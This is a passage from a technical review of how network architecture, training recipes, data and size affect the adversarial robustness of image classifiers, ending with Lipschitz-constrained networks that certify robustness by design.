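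The four studies agree that the last stage should have less capacity, but differ on how wide the other stages should be. WRN-34-R is very wide in its first two stages, whereas the later studies recommend deep and narrow networks. Peng and colleagues measure the balance by dividing the number of channels $W_i$ in each stage by the number of blocks $D_i$, then averaging over all n stages except the last:

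$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{W_i}{D_i}.$$

The first three stages of ResNet-50 have 3, 4 and 6 blocks, with 64, 128 and 256 channels in their 3 × 3 convolutions, so the ratio of channels to blocks averages 32. The most robust networks of the same size had average ratios between 7.5 and 13.5.

We can apply the same measure to the CIFAR-10 networks, whose multipliers act on 16, 32 and 64 channels. WRN-34-10 has a ratio of 48 and WRN-34-R has 96. WRN-A1, the smallest network that follows the proportions recommended by Shihua Huang and colleagues, has a ratio of about 11. Two groups using different datasets and training recipes thus found nearly the same ratio. WRN-34-R's ratio is much higher, and its advantage over WRN-34-12 probably comes partly from using twice the computation. In tests by Shihua Huang and colleagues, WRN-A1 was about as robust as WRN-34-R with roughly a quarter of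 the parameters and operations.

The limit on depth may depend partly on the training method. In the one-step training on ImageNet, networks that were too deep and narrow suffered catastrophic overfitting to the training attack. Training with a multi-step attack might have allowed deeper networks. But Shihua Huang and colleagues trained with a multi-step attack and also saw robustness fall in very deep, narrow networks, so the training method is unlikely to be the only cause.

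Results for squeeze-and-excitation blocks also differ between studies. On CIFAR-10, adding the standard block to a large network lowered PGD accuracy from 57.5% to 56.9%. Shihua Huang and colleagues suspected that the block amplified or suppressed some channels too strongly. They added a skip connection around it, which raised accuracy to 57.9%. On ImageNet, the standard block raised robust accuracy by about two points.

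Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to the reduction ratio r. A squeeze-and-excitation block passes its channel averages through a layer with 1/r as many units as channels. The CIFAR-10 experiment used r = 16 and the ImageNet one r = 4. When Peng's team trained wide residual networks with r from 2 to 64, robustness fell as r rose, which supports their explanation. But these networks were less robust than the plain one only when r was above 32. The block should therefore still have helped at r = 16, so the reduction ratio is probably not the whole explanation. The block reduced robustness on CIFAR-10 by only 0.6 points, and differences in block design, network size or training recipe could reverse an effect that small.

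Another disagreement concerns the stem, the first few layers, which shrink the image before the main stages. ResNet-50 uses a 7 × 7 convolution that moves two pixels at a time, followed by max pooling. Most attention-based networks instead cut the image into non-overlapping square patches. Peng and colleagues tested both designs in ResNet-50, again with one-step adversarial training and PGD at 4/255.

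| Stem | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.1% | 30.6% |
| Patches of 4 × 4 pixels, no overlap | 55.4% | 31.7% |
| The same patches, moving 3 pixels at a time | 55.8% | 32.4% |
| The same patches, moving 2 pixels at a time | 56.6% | 32.8% |
| The same patches, moving 1 pixel at a time | 56.7% | 33.2% |
| Convolution with later downsampling, no max pooling | 57.1% | 33.1% |

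They conclude that overlapping convolutions are better than separate patches. Results improved steadily with more overlap, which is good evidence for this, but smaller steps also leave larger feature maps for later layers to process, so extra computation may explain some of the gain. Every alternative beat the original stem with its max pooling. However, all of these networks used ReLU, and patches work much better with a smooth activation.

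### From ResNet to ConvNeXt, one step at a time

ConvNeXt is a convolutional network whose designers started from ResNet-50 and changed it step by step to resemble the attention-based Swin. One change was to use depth-wise convolutions, which filter each channel separately. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, repeated these steps with adversarial training. They trained each version on clean images and then for 16 epochs against a one-step attack at 4/255. They tested each version on 1,000 images with the two gradient-based attacks from AutoAttack. They also used an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 2, which they had not used in training.

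| Network | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 28.1% | 16.7% |
| GELU instead of ReLU | 61.8% | 29.6% | 13.6% |
| Wider depth-wise convolutions | 63.0% | 28.5% | 19.6% |
| Patch stem | 61.4% | 27.4% | 35.4% |
| Patch stem and GELU | 64.4% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| Patch stem, GELU and wider depth-wise convolutions | 64.6% | 35.0% | 38.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 65.2% | 37.9% | 29.5% |

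Used alone, the patch stem slightly lowered robustness to ℓ∞ attacks and GELU raised it by 1.5 points, but together they raised it by 5.3 points. A researcher testing one component at a time would therefore have rejected the patch stem, even though it is among the most useful changes to a network that already has GELU. With 1,000 test images, each figure has a sampling error of about 1.4 points, which is too small to explain the joint effect.

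This also reduces the apparent conflict over stems. Peng and colleagues compared stems in networks with ReLU, and Croce and Hein did not test the convolutional stem with later downsampling, so the two experiments do not show which stem is better in a network with a smooth activation. Both show that ResNet-50's original stem can be improved.

Some steps towards ConvNeXt reduced robust accuracy. It was 35.5% after the changes in the table and a new distribution of blocks. Switching to blocks that widen in the middle reduced it to 33.3%, and then removing some activation and normalisation layers reduced it to 31.5%. *RobArch* also found both kinds of change harmful, except for removing one normalisation layer per block. Later steps towards ConvNeXt, including layer normalisation and learned scaling of each block's output, raised robust accuracy above 35.5%.

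### Does attention beat convolution?

In an early comparison, Shao and colleagues (2021) suggested that vision transformers, which use attention, resist ℓ∞ attacks better than ResNets do when both have standard training. Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust than CNNs?*, found that the difference disappeared under adversarial training once ResNet-50 used GELU. Peng and colleagues list AutoAttack accuracies at 4/255 on ImageNet of 35.50% for DeiT-S, a vision transformer, and 35.51% for ResNet-50 with GELU. The two networks are also close in size, with 22 million and 26 million parameters respectively.

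Croce and Hein extended the comparison by adversarially training the three convolutional networks for longer (100 epochs). They took the attention-based networks from other groups, which had trained them for the same ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. XCiT-S combines attention with some convolutions. The modified ResNet-50 has a patch stem and depth-wise convolutions.

| Network | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ1 attack |
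|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 68.9% | 36.7% | 19.2% | 3.9% |
| Modified ResNet-50 | 69.9% | 44.0% | 34.3% | 11.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 70.7% | 46.2% | 30.6% | 9.2% |
| DeiT-S | 66.4% | 35.6% | 40.1% | 21.7% |
| XCiT-S | 72.8% | 41.7% | 45.3% | 22.2% |

Against the kind of attack used in training, the best convolutional network leads XCiT-S by 4.5 points. The two convolutional designs with the patch stem also differ far more from the ordinary ResNet-50 than DeiT-S does. The arrangement of convolutions therefore matters more here than replacing them with attention. The training recipes differed, but the group that trained XCiT-S tuned its settings extensively, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the gap.

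The attention-based networks, XCiT-S and DeiT-S, were clearly more robust than any of the convolutional networks to ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, which were not used in training. Part of this advantage may come from how they divide the image into patches. In the shorter experiment, the patch stem alone more than doubled ResNet-50's robustness to ℓ2 attacks. It did not close the whole gap, so attention or some other feature of the attention-based networks probably contributes too.

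Neither vision transformers nor convolutional networks are clearly more robust to attacks that replace one small square of the image with arbitrary content. Earlier work had found transformers more vulnerable, but with a stronger attack, Croce and Hein reduced both DeiT-S and ResNet-50 to almost zero accuracy after standard training. After adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks, accuracy under the patch attack was 21.4% for DeiT-S, 14.5% for ResNet-50 and 21.9% for ConvNeXt-T.

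Training every network with the same recipe can make these comparisons less fair, because an architecture's ranking can depend on the recipe. Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, the small versions of these designs, ended up with no robustness when Peng and colleagues trained them with the fast one-step method they used for ResNets. They suspected the optimiser and learning rate, since these networks usually need different settings. Croce and Hein also used a one-step attack, but they started from cleanly trained networks and used an optimiser common for transformers. ConvNeXt-T was the most robust network in their comparison.

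No architecture has kept the lead on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, either. A large XCiT with 47.6% AutoAttack accuracy on ImageNet was ahead until RobArch-L, a convolutional network of the same size, reached 48.9%. Peng and colleagues reported 38.6% for Swin-B in their comparison at the time. In 2024, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained Swin-B with a newer adversarial recipe and obtained 56.1% at the same perturbation budget, so changing the training moved this architecture from last of the three to first.

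### Forty pretrained networks

Many engineers take a network already trained on a large collection of pictures and adapt it to their own task, which is called fine-tuning. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (August 2025) compares a broad range of architectures in this setting. It covers 40 pretrained networks, built from 19 architectures with 5 to 90 million parameters. By its count, 18 of the networks rely on attention, 17 on convolution and 5 on both.

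The study adapted each of 40 networks to six small datasets, each with between about 1,000 and 7,000 training pictures: photographs of everyday objects, aircraft, flowers, pets and cars, and satellite pictures of land use. It used two losses, plain adversarial training and TRADES, both with ten attack steps at 4/255, and three fine-tuning protocols: updating all weights for 50 epochs, doing so for 5 epochs, and training only a new final layer for 50 epochs. This makes 40 × 2 × 3 × 6 = 1,440 configurations.

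The study tested each configuration on clean images, on common corruptions such as noise and blur, and against AutoAttack in the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms, for a total of 7,200 measurements. One overall score sums the accuracies over the 30 combinations of dataset and test. Another sums the ranks, so that one very good result cannot make up for many poor ones.

With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, a convolutional network did best on every dataset. The best overall was a ConvNeXt-Base pretrained with labels on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet, and fine-tuned with TRADES. Its accuracy averaged 66% over the 30 tests. Two versions of CoAtNet-2, a hybrid of convolution and attention, came next, averaging about 63%. Another ConvNeXt-Base came fourth, so no purely attention-based network reached the top four.

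The best architecture depends on the size of the network. The small ConvNeXt took the first three places among networks of 25 to 30 million parameters, and CoaT, another hybrid, came first among those of 5 to 10 million. The study concludes that hybrids are the best choice at the smaller size, but the evidence is less clear because the study labels EdgeNeXt, which took second and third place, a convolutional network in its tables and a hybrid in its discussion.

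How much architecture matters also depends on how much fine-tuning the engineer can do. The best averages were only about 41% with 5 epochs of fine-tuning and 43% when only a new final layer was trained. In both cases, networks adversarially pretrained on ImageNet took the first three places. With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best of them came ninth. An engineer with little computing time should therefore care more about whether the pretraining was adversarial than about the type of layer.

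The ranking does not necessarily conflict with Croce and Hein's finding that attention transfers better to unseen attacks. Two of the five tests were ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks with the same budgets, but the overall scores give clean images and ordinary corruptions as much weight as each attack, so ConvNeXt could lead overall even if attention-based networks did better against ℓ1 attacks. The tasks and training also differed.

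This result is hard to interpret mainly because architecture and pretraining vary together. Four of the networks were pretrained on images without labels or captions, for instance by filling in hidden parts of an image, and all four use attention. If this kind of pretraining is a poor starting point for robust fine-tuning, it lowers the average for attention-based networks for a reason other than attention. The comparison can't test this because it includes no convolutional network with the same pretraining.

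The large models in each group also cover few designs. All seven large convolutional networks are versions of ConvNeXt-Base, while the ten large attention-based ones come from three designs. Comparing convolution with attention at this size therefore means comparing one successful convolutional design with three attention-based ones. ConvNeXt also borrows many features from Swin, which makes it even harder to credit its success to convolution itself.

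Some pairs of networks are better matched, such as ConvNeXt-Base and one version of ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer. They are similar in size, and both were pretrained on labelled pictures from essentially the same large collection. ConvNeXt-Base ranked first, and ViT-Base was outside the top four. This is better evidence for ConvNeXt than the group averages, but the networks' original developers used different pretraining recipes. Each configuration also got only 140 minutes of tuning, so slower networks had fewer trials.

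The choice of loss also affects the comparison. TRADES helps convolutional and hybrid networks more than attention-based ones, so the lead of convolutional networks would probably be smaller under plain adversarial training. To isolate the effect of attention, researchers would have to pretrain both kinds of network on the same images with the same objective, tune each equally well, and then fine-tune them with several losses. This would take far more compute than adapting public weights.

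## How does architecture compare with training method, data and compute?

Under adversarial training, a better arrangement of layers adds between almost nothing and about nine percentage points of robust accuracy. The table compares this with the gains from other changes. The figures for data and size come from *RobustBench*, a public ranking that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain. The VGG16 figures come from *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025), and most of the others come from experiments already discussed. All are accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, except for the new residual block, which was tested with Carlini and Wagner's attack.

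| Change | Network and data | Before | After | Gain in points | Did anything else change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard to adversarial training | VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 33.2% | 33.2 | Only tuning |
| Standard to adversarial training | Swin-B, ImageNet | 0.0% | 56.1% | 56.1 | Yes, other training settings |
| Plain adversarial training to TRADES | WRN-34-12, CIFAR-10 | 49.2% | 51.8% | 2.6 | No |
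| Longer training, weight averaging and augmentation | RobustResNet-A1, CIFAR-10 | 54.4% | 59.4% | 5.0 | Yes, three changes at once |
| Newer adversarial training recipe | Swin-B, ImageNet | 38.3% | 56.2% | 17.9 | Yes, two groups and many settings |
| Extra photographs | WRN-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 57.1% | 65.9% | 8.7 | Possibly training settings |
| Better generated images | WRN-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 66.1% | 70.7% | 4.6 | Yes, two groups |
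| Seven times as many parameters | WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 63.4% | 66.1% | 2.7 | Compute rises with size |
| Larger version of one design | ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 49.5% | 57.7% | 8.2 | Compute rises with size |
| New residual block, equal size | Large residual network, CIFAR-10 | 54.5% | 57.8% | 3.3 | No |
| Redesigned network, equal size | ResNet-50 to RobArch-S, ImageNet | 35.0% | 44.1% | 9.1 | Two groups, same settings |
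| Redesigned network, generated images | WRN-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 70.7% | 71.1% | 0.4 | Yes, two groups |
| Attention instead of convolution | ConvNeXt-B to Swin-B, ImageNet | 55.8% | 56.2% | 0.3 | No |

Adversarial training has by far the largest effect. At these budgets, ordinary networks have no robust accuracy after standard training, so differences between their architectures don't show up. Croce and colleagues list 0.00% robust accuracy for both a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

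The remaining factors have no fixed order of importance, because the size of each effect depends on which alternatives we compare. Architecture makes a difference of nine points if we start from ResNet-50, whose designers did not aim for robustness, and a third of a point if we compare two modern designs. The training recipe makes a difference of 2.6 points between two good losses and almost 18 points between an older and a newer way of training Swin-B.

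The effects also depend on each other, so we can't add them up. Among networks that Gowal's group trained with extra photographs in 2020, moving from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 added 3.1 points. LAS-AT, another method in the ranking, apparently used only the standard CIFAR-10 images, and a nearly sixfold increase in parameters added 1.4 points. Larger networks therefore seem to help more with more training images. The returns from size also diminish. In another series of networks trained on generated images, going from 70 layers to 106 added only 0.4 points.

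### One network, several training objectives

Brooks and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and changed the training objective. They trained a VGG16 on CIFAR-10 to increase its margins, the distances from pictures to the decision boundary, in two ways. The simpler method, by Elsayed and colleagues, approximates the margin to a competing class j as

$$R(x) \approx \frac{s_y(x)-s_j(x)}{\|\nabla s_y(x)-\nabla s_j(x)\|_1},$$

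where s is a class score and y the true class. The more complex method, DyART, searches for the nearest boundary point with the FAB attack, gives most weight to the smallest margins and computes how each margin changes with the network's weights.

| Training of VGG16 | Clean accuracy | Adaptive PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Simple margin loss | 87.4% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
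| With initial standard training and more weight on small margins | 83.6% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| DyART | 72.8% | 33.5% | 33.2% |

The third method looks the most robust under adaptive PGD, but almost none of that robustness remains under AutoAttack. A likely reason is that the simple loss, to save computation, treats the denominator of R as a constant when updating the weights. Doubling all the class scores doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the true margin stays the same, but the updates still favour larger scores because they ignore the change in the denominator. Training can then inflate the scores without moving the decision boundary. Very large scores mask the gradients of cross-entropy, which the adaptive PGD in this test uses. Brooks and colleagues did not test this explanation.

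They also added parts of DyART to the simple loss. Measuring the margin more accurately with FAB did not help, and no variant exceeded 0.13% accuracy under AutoAttack. They suspect DyART succeeds because it computes the derivative of the margin accurately, but they did not remove that part alone from DyART, so the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

Tuning mattered about as much as the objective. Brooks and colleagues report two DyART networks, one chosen for clean accuracy and the other for accuracy under adaptive PGD. The first had 84.9% clean accuracy but 0.01% under AutoAttack; the second is in the table. The original DyART network, a WRN-28-10, has 63.9% robust accuracy in the public ranking. Its training used ten million generated images and weight averaging, both of which Brooks and colleagues left out. The same objective can therefore give robust accuracy anywhere from near zero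 to 64%, depending on the network, the data and the settings.

### What the leading networks changed

As of May 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 network in the ranking by Croce and colleagues was a WRN-94-16 from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024). It has 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% clean accuracy. The best network from 2021 in the ranking has 66.6% robust accuracy, and the highest score has since risen in three steps.

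*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Zekai Wang et al., 2023) raised it to 70.7% with the same WRN-70-16 architecture and, according to RobustBench, 50 million generated images. Gowal's group had reached 66.1% with this architecture in 2021 using 100 million generated images. Image quality therefore seems to matter more than quantity, although other settings may also have changed.

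Peng and colleagues then redesigned the network and reached 71.1%, also with 50 million generated images. Of the three steps, only this one changed the architecture while keeping the network about the same size, and it accounts for 0.4 of the 7.2 points gained since 2021. Each figure has a sampling error of about 0.5 points, because the test set has 10,000 images. Bartoldson and colleagues added the last 2.6 points with an ordinary wide residual network that has 15 blocks per stage instead of 11.

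Size alone doesn't explain the improvement. Their second network, WRN-82-8, reaches 71.6% with roughly 80 million parameters, while WRN-70-16 has 267 million. Its shape may have helped, since its ratio of channels to blocks is about 15, closer to the range that Peng and colleagues recommend than the ratio of 35 in WRN-70-16. But better data or longer training could also explain the result, and the ranking does not separate these causes.

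The top two ImageNet networks have the same architecture, Swin-L. The leader, trained with MIMIR, has 59.7% robust accuracy, compared with 59.6% for a network that Liu and colleagues published in 2023, a difference of six of the 5,000 test images. MIMIR adds a form of masked image modelling, in which a network learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures. With the smaller Swin-B, MIMIR does slightly worse than Liu and colleagues' recipe, so its lead is not evidence of a better method.

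Liu and colleagues made a much larger gain, from about 49% to almost 60%. Attention explains little of it, because their convolutional ConvNeXt-L reached 58.5%. Most of it must have come from the training recipe and from larger networks.

No newer network has overtaken these leaders in the ranking, but this may partly reflect a lack of submissions. Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the ranking's most recent model dates from 2024. The ranking also excludes some unusual building blocks, because Croce and colleagues accept only networks that have useful gradients, contain no randomness and run no optimisation loop when they classify a picture. They argue that components which break these rules often only mask gradients.

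One new component, MeanSparse, did appear to take first place. It is added to an already trained network and suppresses small variations of each feature around its mean. Bunzel ranks networks with MeanSparse as the most robust on both datasets, with robust accuracy of 75.3% on CIFAR-10 and 62.1% on ImageNet. In the tables of Croce and colleagues, the same networks reach 73.1% and 58.9%, slightly below the leading networks with the same architectures but without MeanSparse.

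According to RobustBench, the CIFAR-100 figure is lower because an attack adapted to MeanSparse removed the apparent gain. MeanSparse raised robust accuracy from 42.7% to 44.8% under ordinary AutoAttack, but an attack that used a smooth approximation to the new step reduced it to 42.3%. The same correction probably explains the lower figures on the other two datasets. An apparent gain of two or three points from a new layer therefore needs to be tested with an attack adapted to that layer, even when the gain holds under AutoAttack.

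### The price in clean accuracy

Extra data and larger networks often raise clean and robust accuracy together. Extra photographs raised the clean accuracy of Gowal's WRN-70-16 from 85.3% to 91.1%. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. To estimate the drop, Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained networks from the public ranking with networks trained in the standard way, first with the best available and then with those of the same or a similar architecture.

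| Dataset and attack budget | Average loss against the best standard network | Average loss against a matched architecture |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 12.0 points | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 7.7 points | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 29.5 points | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

The matched comparison is more useful here because the best standard networks often have newer designs and far more training data. It reduces the apparent loss of accuracy by about a third on CIFAR-10 and half on ImageNet, but the remaining loss is large.

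Bunzel's claim that the matched comparison isolates the effect of adversarial training is too strong, because 94 of the 184 matches are to a related architecture rather than the same one. Using only exact matches lowers the average loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 17.5 to 14.0 points, but makes little difference on CIFAR-10. Training data and recipes can also differ within a pair. For example, the CIFAR-10 WRN-70-16 by Zekai Wang and colleagues is matched to a smaller WRN-40-8 with 95.3% clean accuracy. It scores only 2.1 points lower, but it was also trained on 50 million generated images. A WRN-70-16 given standard training on those images might do better than the WRN-40-8, in which case the true loss would be larger.

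The averages also include many old networks. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of robust networks rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. The clean accuracy lost to adversarial training is therefore not fixed, but architectures, network sizes and recipes all changed in that time, and Bunzel's data don't show which of these reduced the loss.

### Distance to the decision boundary

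Robust accuracy shows only whether an attack succeeds within a budget. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how far images are from the decision boundary and how sharply it curves. For each image, they searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that alters the network's answer, then for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions.

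One study compared a ResNet-50 and a WRN-70-16, each with standard and with adversarial training, on 100 CIFAR-10 images. Adversarial training moved the decision boundary much further from the images and made it flatter. The standard ResNet-50 was fragile in many independent directions. Moving the images an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 along the nearest direction reduced its accuracy to 0%, and so did moving them the same distance along the tenth-nearest. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 65.4% accuracy in the first case and 87.2% in the second.

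The two standard networks had similar boundary distances. The two adversarially trained networks differed more, and the boundary was further away for WRN-70-16. Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial training settings matter more than architecture, and that both matter much less than whether the network was adversarially trained at all.

The evidence for the first part of this ranking is weak, because the two adversarially trained networks differ in architecture as well as in training settings. Paiton and colleagues attribute the gap between them to the settings because architecture made little difference under standard training. But architecture may matter more under adversarial training, where a larger network can fit the attacked pictures better. Extra data may also have contributed. Gowal's group published versions of this WRN-70-16 for ℓ2 attacks with and without extra data.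 Robust accuracy is 80.5% with the extra data and 74.5% without it, compared with 69.2% for the ResNet-50.

The result also provides little evidence about attention or new kinds of layer, because both networks are residual and convolutional. Each CIFAR-10 network was trained only once, although five runs on MNIST gave similar results. The curvature measurements for WRN-70-16 used only ten images. The large effect of adversarial training is much better established, because it agrees with results for many other networks.

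### Can architecture matter as much as the training method?

Shihua Huang and colleagues claim that architectural components can affect robustness "as much as, if not more than, different AT methods", where AT means adversarial training. They adversarially trained all of their networks and considered three losses: plain adversarial training, TRADES and MART, which treats misclassified pictures differently. Their claim is therefore about the choice between forms of adversarial training, so it does not contradict Paiton and colleagues, whose comparison involves standard training.

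On this reading, the claim is plausible. In the table of effect sizes, the new residual block adds 3.3 points and switching from plain adversarial training to TRADES adds 2.6. The two effects are of similar size, but we can't tell from these figures which is larger because the attacks differ. When Shihua Huang's group repeated its experiments, the results for each block typically varied by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. On CIFAR-100, the new block added 2.7 points under Carlini and Wagner's attack and 4.1 under PGD.

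The claim is less convincing if "training method" also includes data, training length and weight averaging. The group's longer training recipe improved its smallest network more than the new block improved a large one, and the group's architecture helps less when the recipe is better.

The claim also does not imply that a good architecture could replace adversarial training. Testing that would require training the improved networks only on clean images and attacking them with perturbations of up to 8/255. The group's main comparisons do not include this test, and the standard networks in the public ranking have no robust accuracy at that perturbation size.

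## Can a network's sensitivity be bounded by design?

Nearly all the robust accuracies so far count the images on which an attack failed, so a better attack could lower them. The strongest architectural approach avoids this by building a network only from layers that cannot amplify a change in their input. The whole network then cannot amplify a change either, and this bound holds for every image and every attack, whatever the training data.

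### From layers to a certificate

If one layer has Lipschitz constant L₁ and the next has L₂, a change of length r in the input has length at most L₁r after the first layer and at most L₂L₁r after the second. For a network of K layers,

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f_K\circ\cdots\circ f_1)\;\le\;\prod_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{Lip}(f_k).$$

In the ℓ2 norm, the Lipschitz constant of a layer of weighted sums is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. The ReLU's Lipschitz constant is 1.

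This product is a safe bound but can be very loose. If one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, the two layers together leave both values unchanged, but the product is 4. For an ordinary 20-layer network in which each layer has a spectral norm of 2, the product is about a million. Designers therefore usually make every layer 1-Lipschitz, which keeps the product at or below 1.

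Suppose the vector of class scores F(x) is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm. A change δ to the picture then changes the scores by a vector v no longer than δ. The gap between the top score and a rival shrinks fastest when v lowers one and raises the other by the same amount, ‖v‖/√2 each, so it shrinks by at most √2‖δ‖. The answer y therefore cannot change within the radius

$$r(x)=\frac{F_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y}F_j(x)}{\sqrt2}.$$

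A budget of 36/255, or about 0.141, needs a gap of about 0.20, and a budget of 1 needs a gap of 1.41. If the network's constant is L instead of 1, the radius is divided by L. Computing the radius takes one run of the network and no attack.

A large gap doesn't guarantee a stable prediction unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares an ordinary ResNet-56 with a 1-Lipschitz network on one CIFAR-10 picture. The ResNet's gap is 10.2, but changing the picture by an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07 is enough to reduce it to zero. The 1-Lipschitz network's prediction for the same picture is guaranteed not to change within a radius of 0.24. A wrong prediction can also be certified as stable, so certified accuracy counts only the certified pictures that the network classifies correctly.

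### What ReLU loses under the constraint

A large radius can be certified only if the gap grows almost as fast as the constraint allows with distance from the decision boundary. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved that a ReLU network can do this only if it is linear. Their theorem covers networks whose layers have spectral norms of at most 1 and whose activations act on each value separately, never decrease and are 1-Lipschitz. If the gradient of such a network's output has length 1 almost everywhere, the network computes a linear function.

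The absolute value |x| is the simplest function that a ReLU network cannot represent when each layer's norm is limited to 1. The usual construction is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the layer that maps x to (x, −x) has norm √2, and so does the layer that adds the results. Scaling both down to norm 1 gives |x|/2, which has half the slope. A ReLU passes on a change only when its input is positive, so a constrained network that keeps its units active to preserve the slope can compute only a linear function.

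Anil and colleagues replaced the ReLU with GroupSort, which divides the values in a layer into groups and sorts each group. The version with groups of two, called MaxMin, outputs the larger value and then the smaller one. Sorting only rearranges values, so it doesn't shrink small changes in its input. With MaxMin, a network whose layers each have a norm of 1 can compute |x| exactly. The first layer produces (x/√2, −x/√2), MaxMin turns this into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and a final layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 returns |x|.

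Anil and colleagues measured the difference on artificial tasks in which the best possible 1-Lipschitz function scores 1. With 512 inputs and three layers, a ReLU network scored 0.46, a MaxMin network scored 0.72, and a network that sorted all the values in each layer scored 1.00. With seven layers, the ReLU network reached only 0.49 and the MaxMin network 0.88. Networks that sort whole layers are often harder to train, so later work mostly uses MaxMin.

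In the ℓ2 norm, however, sorting isn't essential. The larger of two values a and b is (a + b + |a − b|)/2 and the smaller is (a + b − |a − b|)/2, so MaxMin amounts to a rotation, an absolute value and a rotation back. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) take the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leave the rest unchanged. On CIFAR-10 this gave 73.2% certified accuracy at 36/255, compared with 72.7% for MaxMin.

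Even the ReLU works if the network has a suitable skip connection, since x − 2ReLU(x) equals −|x|. Adding the constants of the two branches would give a bound of 3, but a separate argument shows that layers of this form are 1-Lipschitz. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, proved that residual ReLU networks of this kind can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded region. According to Brau and colleagues, it is still an open question whether this holds for functions with several outputs, which a classifier with more than two classes needs. The lost expressive power is therefore a good reason to change how ReLUs are used, but it doesn't prove that they must be replaced.

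### Making a convolution preserve length

A matrix can meet the constraint by shrinking every vector, but then the scores hardly differ. An orthogonal matrix instead preserves the length of every vector. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* that the transpose of an orthogonal matrix is also orthogonal, so the training gradient keeps its length too as it passes back through a square layer.

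One way to obtain such a matrix is the Cayley transform. Take any square matrix B of freely trainable numbers, form A = B − Bᵀ, and compute

$$Q=(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}.$$

Q is always orthogonal, so training can change B in any direction without breaking the constraint. For example, if A has rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0), Q is the rotation with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6).

Convolutions are harder because their filters overlap. The filter (1/√2, 1/√2) has length 1, but it turns the constant row 1, 1, 1, … into √2, √2, √2, …, so normalising each filter is not enough. Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, solved this by constraining the convolution after a Fourier transform. For a layer with c input and c output channels, and filters that wrap around the edges of the picture, the steps are as follows:

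1. Apply the Fourier transform to every input channel. Each frequency now has a vector of c complex numbers, one per channel.
2. Transform the filters in the same way, which gives a c × c matrix for each frequency.
3. Apply the Cayley transform to each of these matrices, using the complex conjugate of the transpose.
4. Multiply each frequency's vector by its new matrix.
5. Transform the result back into ordinary feature maps.

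The method works because convolution mixes channels but not frequencies, so it reduces to a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency. Each multiplication preserves the length of the vector it acts on, and so does the Fourier transform with the right scaling. The output is real, although the intermediate numbers are complex.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, keep the Fourier steps but replace the Cayley transform with

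$$W=I-2V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top},$$

where V has fewer columns than rows. This matrix reverses the part of a vector that lies in the space spanned by the columns of V and leaves the rest alone. If V is the single column (1, 0), it turns (3, 4) into (−3, 4). The matrix to invert has only as many rows as V has columns, which saves time and memory. A single layer can only reflect, so it can't represent every orthogonal matrix, but a network can build up rotations by stacking such layers.

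The formula is also exact, apart from rounding. Two earlier methods use repeated approximation, and Lai and colleagues note that stopping too early can leave a layer that slightly amplifies its input. They found that one of these methods could lose orthogonality even with 64-bit arithmetic.

*LipNeXt* drops convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a wrap-around filter acting on a single channel preserves length only if it has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the channel sideways or up and down. Their network therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, the network cannot combine information from different positions before the final pooling, and its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 falls from 73.2% to 53.6%.

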